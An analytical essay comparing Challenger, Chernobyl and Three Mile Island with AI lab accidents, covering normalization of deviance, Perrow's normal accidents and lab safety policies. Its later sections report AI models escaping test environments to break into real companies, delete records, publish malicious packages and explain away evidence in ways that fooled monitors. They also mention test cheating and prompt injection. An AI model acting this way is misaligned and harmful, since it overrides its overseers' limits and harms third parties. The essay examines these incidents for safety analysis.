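# Challenger, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as Analogies for AI Lab Accidents

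## What do Hendrycks and his co-authors argue from the three disasters?

AI labs are the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models. Researchers who worry about serious accidents at these labs often compare the labs with organizations that ran other hazardous technologies. They repeatedly cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) base an argument on all three disasters in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper for general readers from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

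Challenger broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Millions of schoolchildren were watching because the crew included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher NASA had picked from more than 10,000 applicants.

On 26 April 1986, a night crew at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a safety test. Explosions destroyed the reactor, and radioactive particles contaminated large parts of Europe. About thirty plant workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths differ widely.

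On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Nobody died and little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by cause. People may misuse AI on purpose, competition may push companies and countries to cut corners, an AI system may pursue its own goals, or an organization may have an accident. The authors discuss the three disasters under the last of these, "organizational risks", to show that accidents happen even when the other causes are absent.

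Hendrycks and his co-authors note that NASA lost Challenger despite having some of the best engineers in the world and every reason to want the flight to go well. They also argue that an organization can cause a disaster without an enemy or a competitor. By 1986 the space race with the Soviet Union had largely died down, Chernobyl was a state project with no international competitor, and Three Mile Island had "few outside influences". They add a fourth case, from April 1979, when a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died.

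Hendrycks and his co-authors then argue that we should expect accidents in AI because they happen even with nuclear reactors, which are better understood and more tightly regulated. Reactors rest on well-established physics, and engineers test their components to extremes. AI has no comparable theory. Its developers cannot fully explain how their own models work, and the industry's standards are much looser than those of nuclear power or rocketry.

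Two more observations support the same conclusion. Experts are bad at predicting breakthroughs. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but within a few years he was overseeing the first reactor. Flaws can also go unnoticed for years in systems that look finished. The Go-playing program KataGo was far stronger than its human opponents until researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

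Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that accidents in complex systems are "inevitable". They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who traced some accidents to interactions between parts that nobody could fully foresee. They therefore argue that labs should both work to prevent accidents and make sure that any that happen do not grow into catastrophes.

The argument includes one real accident at an AI lab. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. This kind of training gives each output a score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. During a code cleanup, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward the outputs that should have scored lowest. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

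This incident is good evidence that a single mistake can reverse a model's behavior and that hours can pass before anyone steps in, but it is poor evidence about catastrophes because the result was offensive text. For large-scale harm, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on hypothetical cases, such as a dangerous model that leaks and can then be copied by anyone, or an experiment in which researchers deliberately train a harmful system to study it and it proves more dangerous than they expected.

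They also tell a story about an invented company. Its chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers, but the other executives outvote the officer. When the officer objects to the model after that, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine after the last warning. The officer resigns, and terrorists use the following model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Although fictional, this story is the part of the chapter closest to what happened at NASA before Challenger.

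Their main proposals are outside "red teams" that attack a lab's systems to find weaknesses, positive evidence of safety before training begins, gradual release, plans for incidents, a chief risk officer, internal auditors who report to the board, several layers of safeguards, much stronger information security, and at least 30 percent of research scientists working on safety. Chapter 1 of Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, repeats the whole passage almost word for word, but without these proposals.

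### Was the pressure really low?

The claim that these organizations faced little pressure is the weakest part of the argument. The official investigation of Challenger found evidence against it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to pressures on the shuttle program.

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, and the shuttle had to fly often to be economical. The original plan was for up to 60 flights a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By 1985 NASA had cut its goal to 24 a year by 1990. The nine flights it made in 1985 already strained the system, and the commission doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986.

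The strain was visible at the launch site. Many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took them from other shuttles, which supplied 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed before its last flight. Flights were so close together that NASA held the readiness review for that launch while the previous mission was still in orbit, so the reviewers could not have known that seals in the earlier flight's boosters had been damaged.

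Some of the pressure came from paying customers. NASA carried commercial satellites, and it generally agreed when their owners wanted a different launch date. One such request, for the Westar satellite, changed the major payloads of four flights. Another time, an engine shut down on the launch pad, and NASA moved the delayed commercial payload onto the next flight to satisfy more customers. The next three or four flights were all postponed.

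One finding in the same chapter supports Hendrycks and colleagues. The commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision to launch Challenger, and all of them swore that nobody outside had intervened. The claim therefore holds in the narrow sense that no outsider pushed NASA into this particular launch. But the schedule had put pressure on the whole organization for years. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this a few pages later, when they write that keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety.

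The commission's explanation of the pressure to fly is more awkward for Hendrycks and his co-authors than the pressure itself. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints the commission's finding that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way into space created "relentless pressure" to fly more. Part of the pressure therefore came from the shuttle's privileged position at home, where NASA had no real alternative to it.

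Chernobyl looks similar. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, lists Chernobyl under "permanent rush cultures". The Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built faster to meet urgent demand for energy, and in the constant haste the industry ignored hazards and design flaws. Pressure also affected the safety test, which the operators delayed for many hours so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories with production quotas to meet. Hendrycks and colleagues blame an "inadequately prepared night shift crew", which was running the test because of the delay.

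For Three Mile Island they offer only the remark about few outside influences. Sverdlovsk is an odd choice, since the Soviet military laboratory handling anthrax there in 1979 existed because of the Cold War, even if it had no commercial competitor.

### Does the argument survive?

Even if the pressure was real in at least two of the cases, the conclusion that AI labs can have serious accidents still holds. The analogy would even be stronger, because AI labs are in a race. Hendrycks and colleagues devote a separate chapter to that race, and Hendrycks writes in the textbook that competition makes AI companies "move ever more hastily". Fortune (2026) described the companies' chief executives as locked in an "arms race" in its coverage of a February summit in New Delhi. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview for Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*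 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

The remedy depends on whether hurry helped cause the disasters. If good organizations fail even when nobody is hurrying them, it makes sense to look for a fix inside them, and most of the chapter's proposals are internal changes. But if hurry was one of the causes, a chief risk officer at a racing company has a much harder job. The Rogers Commission told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a slower schedule for training and releasing models, which a lab with close competitors is unlikely to adopt alone. Hendrycks and colleagues do ask for safety regulation and international coordination, but in the chapter on the AI race, which does not draw on the three disasters.

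In that chapter they also suggest that countries might develop advanced AI together in a single project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, to reduce the risk of a race. Challenger and Chernobyl give reason for caution. The Shuttle belonged to a government agency and the Chernobyl reactor to a state-run industry, and public control did not keep either program from hurrying. A single AI project with a deadline and impatient sponsors could be rushed in the same way.

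### What three chosen cases can prove

Hendrycks and colleagues chose these events because they were disasters, which is a good way to refute a general claim. A single counterexample, such as NASA's Challenger accident, is enough to disprove the belief that an organization with excellent staff and good intentions will not have a catastrophic accident.

The three cases cannot show how often such accidents happen. Estimating that requires knowing how many organizations ran comparable risks, for how long, and how many of them avoided disaster. Three disasters would be a terrible record for ten such organizations but a very good one for ten thousand, and the accounts of the disasters would be the same either way. It is similarly hard to identify causes from disasters alone. Overtime, missing parts and ignored warnings stand out in a disaster report, but they may have been just as common at organizations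 where nothing went wrong and no commission investigated.

"Inevitable" is a stronger claim still. It is true in the sense that if an organization has a fixed chance *p* of a catastrophe each year, and the years are independent, its chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. But the risk over any given period depends heavily on *p*. At 1 percent a year, the chance is about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. At 0.01 percent a year, it is about 1 percent over a century. We can't tell from three chosen disasters which of these yearly rates is closer to the truth for AI labs.

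Hendrycks and colleagues evidently think organizations can lower *p*. Right after calling accidents inevitable, they point to nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control systems whose operators have avoided catastrophe. They give much of the credit to safety culture, the shared attitudes and practices that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety. The two claims are consistent if "inevitable" applies to accidents in general but not to catastrophes. The chapter's opening blurs that distinction by including even Three Mile Island, where nobody died, among its examples of catastrophic accidents.

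Kroll and colleagues object to the word for another reason. They argue that the hazards behind disasters like Challenger and Chernobyl were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. They call it a common misconception that these disasters were freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. If they are right, people could have prevented these disasters, which are then weak evidence that accidents are inevitable in any sense. Kroll and colleagues also name Hendrycks, for a 2021 paper, among researchers who they say wrongly treat AI as too new for traditional ideas of safety. This criticism does not fit the 2023 paper well, since its chapter on organizations borrows most of its ideas from traditional safety research.

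### The "Chernobyl moment"

In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also invoked Chernobyl, but his warning was about a future disaster and how the public and governments would react to it, more than about causes inside organizations. He told *The Guardian* in November, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026) explains in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton used the name for an AI-powered attack on the energy supply, by AI systems alone or by people using them, that would cause a huge power failure and perhaps bring down the financial system. He thought the world could recover and its leaders would finally take notice. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, such an attack would count as malicious use or as a rogue AI, and it could happen even if every lab were well run.

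People disagree about whether such a shock would do any good. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, said in June that almost everyone in the field agrees AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, interprets this partly as a fear for AI's reputation, because Chernobyl still affects how people see nuclear power. But Russell told NDTV that the head of one leading AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Hinton would rather slow down now. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that he was not convinced by the argument that Anthropic should carry on in case China gets there first.

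Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026) relayed an Axios report in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt.

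## How did NASA come to accept a known danger, and do AI labs do the same?

The rubber seals that failed on Challenger had been coming back damaged since 1981. Engineers and managers discussed the damage at repeated reviews and each time decided the shuttle could fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of those reviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called what she found "normalization of deviance", the process by which an organization comes to accept repeated departures from its own standards.

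### From no damage to some damage

Two solid-fuel boosters gave the shuttle most of its thrust at liftoff. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made them in segments in Utah, and crews stacked the segments at the launch site in Florida. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, running around a casing twelve feet across. When the booster ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup. Putty shielded both rings from the heat, and the designers expected hot gas would never touch the rubber.

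Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to close. Some engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers thought the joint would still seal, and NASA kept the design.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the primary rings by 0.053 inches. A year later NASA stopped counting on the backup ring, because it might not seal once the joint had bent. NASA's rules required a backup for a part this important, so in March 1983 managers signed a waiver.

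Engineers found more erosion after the tenth flight, in February 1984. This time they calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held three times the booster's pressure. They concluded that erosion was no reason to stop flying, and the standard changed from no damage to damage up to a limit.

In August 1984 soot got past a joint's first ring, which meant gas had leaked through before the ring sealed. Reviewers accepted this too. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found thick black soot behind the first ring in two joints. Thiokol told NASA that cold made such leaks more likely and that the risk was acceptable.

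In April 1985, hot gas burned through the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, far beyond the limit. Engineers concluded that it had probably never sealed and that a weak leak test had missed the fault, so they raised the test pressure. But the stronger test could blow holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings.

Marshall also imposed a "launch constraint", which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Kroll and colleagues treat Challenger as the standard example of a failure in which different people each know part of a risk and nobody puts the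 parts together.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with temperatures in Florida heading well below freezing, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and at the launch site. The engineers expected the O-rings to be just under 30°F at launch. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist who had warned his management six months earlier that the joint could kill people, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature at the coldest earlier launch.

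Mulloy objected that the data did not support a limit of 53°F, because gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Its senior executive in the room, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody on the call spoke.

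Both sides had argued mostly about the flights with O-ring damage, and nobody had compared them with the flights without it. The commission later made that comparison and found damage on all four flights with O-rings below 65°F, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

### Did anyone break the rules?

NASA accepted damage to the joint through its ordinary review process. Waivers were a routine procedure with its own paperwork, and engineers, including those who objected in January 1986, had signed off on the joint at earlier reviews. Each decision relied on the previous one, so reversing course would have meant explaining why damage that was acceptable last time had become unacceptable. Vaughan began her research expecting to find something like the usual explanation, that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked seven lives, but she concluded that it was wrong.

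Vaughan applied the same reasoning to the teleconference. NASA expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, and Boisjoly had a sound physical argument but very little data on cold O-rings. She argued that the case for delay was weak by the standards everyone in the meeting shared. Her explanation is more worrying than the one in which managers gambled, because an organization can dismiss reckless managers but can't solve the problem that way if people are following the rules.

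In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really a matter of power. Managers wanted to launch, engineers did not, and the managers had the authority to get their way. Lund's testimony to the commission supports Perrow. At earlier reviews Thiokol had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but Lund testified that he felt he had to prove that night that they were not. This reversal broke with NASA's normal practice and helped the managers who wanted to launch.

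I think Vaughan explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than Perrow does, since there was hardly any open conflict then to settle by force, but Perrow better explains the evening before the launch.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote his own appendix to its report. He had asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100, while management estimated 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle.

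Management could point to 24 flights without a loss. If each flight has an independent chance *p* of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. That is 0.79 for the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 and 0.9998 for management's figure of 1 in 100,000, so the record was only 1.27 times as likely under management's figure. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the flights should have given management's a 56 percent chance afterward. It would have taken about 300 flights without a loss to favor management's figure by 20 to 1.

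By the program's end in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses would be about 39 percent, compared with about one in a million at management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The real risk was not constant, since NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, but no plausible correction for this would make management's figure credible. Columbia, the second shuttle lost, broke up in 2003 after insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years and NASA had kept flying, as it had with the joint problem before Challenger.

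Feynman objected mainly to how NASA interpreted its own flight record. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) quote his remark that erosion and leaks were "warnings that something is wrong". NASA had treated each safe return as evidence that the damage did not matter. Some officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which an O-ring failed in tests. Feynman replied that the design called for no erosion. He argued that a bridge designed to carry a load without cracking has no safety factor if that load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

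A good record also means less when conditions change, as they did on the cold morning of Challenger's launch. Kroll and colleagues give the later example of Boeing, which told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX had already worked well on a military tanker. The version on the airliner differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

AI labs face a similar problem with each new model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, is very unlikely. One of its four supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes this unlikely in the new ones. Feynman's objection applies to that claim but not to the other three, which rest on how Anthropic trained and tested the models. Anthropic also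 lists as a limitation of its case that a model's abilities and tendencies might "change suddenly with scale".

Wasil and colleagues want regulators to make developers prove that their systems are safe, which is the burden Thiokol normally carried. One of their example limits is a 1 in 100,000 risk that AI escapes human control. A lab could not demonstrate a risk that low from its track record in time to be useful, because even with independent trials under constant conditions, it would need about 300,000 without a failure to be 95 percent confident. It would instead have to justify the number from an understanding of how its models work.

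### Do AI labs do this?

The invented company in Hendrycks and his co-authors' "Weak Safety Culture" story goes through the process Vaughan described, though their chapter on organizational risks never uses her term. After the risk officer's first warning, a hacker uses the company's model to get further into a bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that particular kind of help but makes no fundamental improvement. At the next meeting, the other executives count the failed attack as a success for their safeguards. NASA's reviewers made the same mistake when they treated the survival of a damaged O-ring as evidence that the rings were safe.

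We can test whether real labs do this by asking whether a lab had a stated standard, breached it, and then redefined the breach as acceptable. Without a standard, there is nothing to deviate from. A company that changes its policy before any breach may be making a bad decision, but it isn't normalizing a deviation.

None of the cases below clearly meets all three conditions. The closest is a change Anthropic made in May 2025. Its safety policy required stronger security for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with those protections, Anthropic narrowed the requirement on theft by its own staff. The requirement no longer covered employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. If Anthropic could not have met the old wording, this is very close to what NASA did with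 erosion. If it could have, the change only clarified the policy, though the timing was unfortunate.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. OpenAI had written into its safety framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies gave competition as a reason for loosening their commitments, and neither did so after a known breach. These decisions look more like the deliberate gamble that Vaughan rejected as an explanation for Challenger, although the companies disclosed them to the public.

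#### The factor of two

The best-documented case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test them, so Anthropic's policy sets a threshold. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

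METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold. News outlets reported this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

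The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

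In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's companion study estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa notes that the team would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, read it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

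Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how large the speed-up was. In a securities filing that month, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

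Anthropic had a stated standard and may well have crossed it by the summer, but it eventually acknowledged this, whereas NASA moved its limit. Anthropic did revise the threshold between its February and August reports, along with one for new biological and chemical weapons. That would count as normalization only if the revision excused something the company had already done, and we can't conclude that just because a revision was made.

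Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces the published estimates from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic document to about 1.7 in another and then to METR's 1.9, all within about six weeks. This rise resembles the slow growth of O-ring damage, except that outsiders could follow the estimates.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public in a position like that of the NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch without knowing about the six waivers.

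#### Missing safeguards and missing standards

A safeguard can also fail without anyone accepting the failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. Nobody had accepted the gap, because nobody had noticed it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", rather than playing the danger down. A sign of normalization would be if the estimate kept rising while the conclusion stayed the same.

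Running models without safeguards inside the lab is a harder case because the companies knew they were doing it. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that labs often have not deployed safeguards on their internal models (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its models broke into another company. This was a planned exemption from the rules for public products. It would become normalization if labs kept the exemption after such break-ins only because none had yet caused a catastrophe. So far, OpenAI has responded differently from NASA by twice pausing training.

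NASA began with a clear rule that hot gas should not touch the O-rings, but an AI lab may sometimes have no such standard to breach. Suppose a lab finds that a new model cheats on 4 percent of its test tasks and releases it anyway. That rate can't breach or meet a standard until someone has decided what rate is too high.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees normalization of deviance among companies that build products on language models. In a December 2025 essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that companies increasingly let a model's output trigger consequential actions, although models do not follow instructions reliably. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads (prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies gradually drop human checks because "it worked last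 time".

Rehberger describes a general drift and doesn't cite a particular company that broke its own written rule, so this case doesn't meet the test either. But his warning about past success is, if anything, stronger than Feynman's, because an attacker, unlike cold weather, can choose to act when it will do the most harm. If attackers leave a system alone until it controls something worth stealing, its record will be perfect until then.

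## Are serious accidents inevitable, or can a well-run AI lab prevent them?

NASA's engineers knew about the damaged O-rings for years. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, did not know what was wrong with their reactor for more than two hours, and they ruined it by following their training. Charles Perrow, whom Hendrycks and his co-authors cite, built his theory of "normal accidents" on Three Mile Island.

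### Two hours at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on the day of the accident, pumps stopped supplying water to the plant's steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. As designed, a relief valve opened to release the pressure, and the reactor shut down within seconds. But radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's core after shutdown, so the core still needed water.

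The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. The operators saw that the water level was high in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. They had learned to avoid filling the system completely, because they would then lose control of its pressure, so they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But with the valve stuck open, the level in the tank could rise while the reactor was losing water, and much of the core ended up uncovered. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that even with the valve open, the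 core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a different detail, a yellow maintenance tag that hid a light for a closed valve in the backup water supply to the steam generators. The tag mattered much less, because an operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The delay added to the confusion but did little to damage the core. The tag is better evidence of how managers ran the control room. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms there were always lit. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

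The commission also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also misread the rising water level and interfered with the injection of cooling water. They avoided a serious accident because the reactor was at 9 percent power and they closed a second valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. The company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

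### Perrow's two conditions

Perrow identified four failures at Three Mile Island. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he writes that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but that together they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. He concluded that two properties of a system make this possible.

The kind of accident Perrow described requires a system to be both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, while an assembly line is not, because a fault in the middle has no unexpected effect on a fault near the end. A system is tightly coupled if one part quickly affects others and leaves little time or slack to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university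 is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. The accident requires both properties because complexity confuses the operators and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work out what is happening.

Testing cannot rule out accidents caused by several parts failing together. A plant with 1,000 parts that can fail has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 41 billion possible sets of four. Nearly all are harmless, but nobody can check them all. Perrow called accidents from such combinations "normal" because they are inherent in the design, although any particular one may be very rare.

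Adding safeguards may not help either, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a more direct example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A backup can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign some technologies if an accident could kill hundreds of people at once.

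Perrow's theory gives Hendrycks and colleagues less support than they suggest. He did not count Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents. He blamed both on large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and called them "clearly avoidable". Of the three disasters, only Three Mile Island fits his theory, and I doubt it fits well. The same combination of failures had already happened in Ohio, and an engineer had written down what it would do at full power, so the combination is hard to call unforeseeable.

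### Were the break-ins of 2026 normal accidents?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases of Claude models breaking into real organizations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

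Anthropic's tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when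 it concluded the target was real.

These cases have some of the complexity Perrow described, because an open connection, a false statement in the prompt and a task with no reachable solution all combined with the models' tendency to explain away evidence. The false statement resembled the relief valve light at Three Mile Island, since it described what the testers had intended and not the actual state of the network. Mythos 5 even treated the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. In a failure Perrow would have recognized, one set of monitors later made the same mistake as the model. When Anthropic tried new monitoring software on the records, these monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and missed the case.

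But the tests were not tightly coupled. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live could have stopped them. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The company also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. I would therefore call them preventable lapses, closer to Challenger than to Three Mile Island as Perrow understood those accidents.

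Preventing the break-ins would not have fixed the models. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right goals and behavior. In September it withdrew that assessment and also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

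The OpenAI case is harder to dismiss as a lapse, because its models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. It also suggests a reason to be more pessimistic than Perrow, who expected the accidents he described to be rare because they require failures to coincide by chance. But a model trying to break into a system searches for a combination of failures that works, and labs run such tests many thousands of times. The three cases Anthropic reported in July came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it had reviewed.

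### Organizations that rarely fail

Other researchers studied organizations that seemed to meet Perrow's conditions but had few disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They called these high-reliability organizations (HROs), meaning organizations that run hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

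Perrow had argued that tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, while complexity requires freedom for the people closest to the problem, and that an organization can hardly provide both. The Berkeley group thought aircraft carriers did provide both. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. At least three people control the setting of the gear that stops each plane on the deck.

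In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues summed up what such organizations do in five habits:

- Preoccupation with failure means treating small faults as possible signs of a larger problem. An industry with this habit would have told every similar plant about Davis-Besse.
- Reluctance to simplify means looking for evidence against the first explanation that fits, such as a light that suggests a valve has closed.
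- Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is actually happening on the front line.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from failures that prevention has missed.
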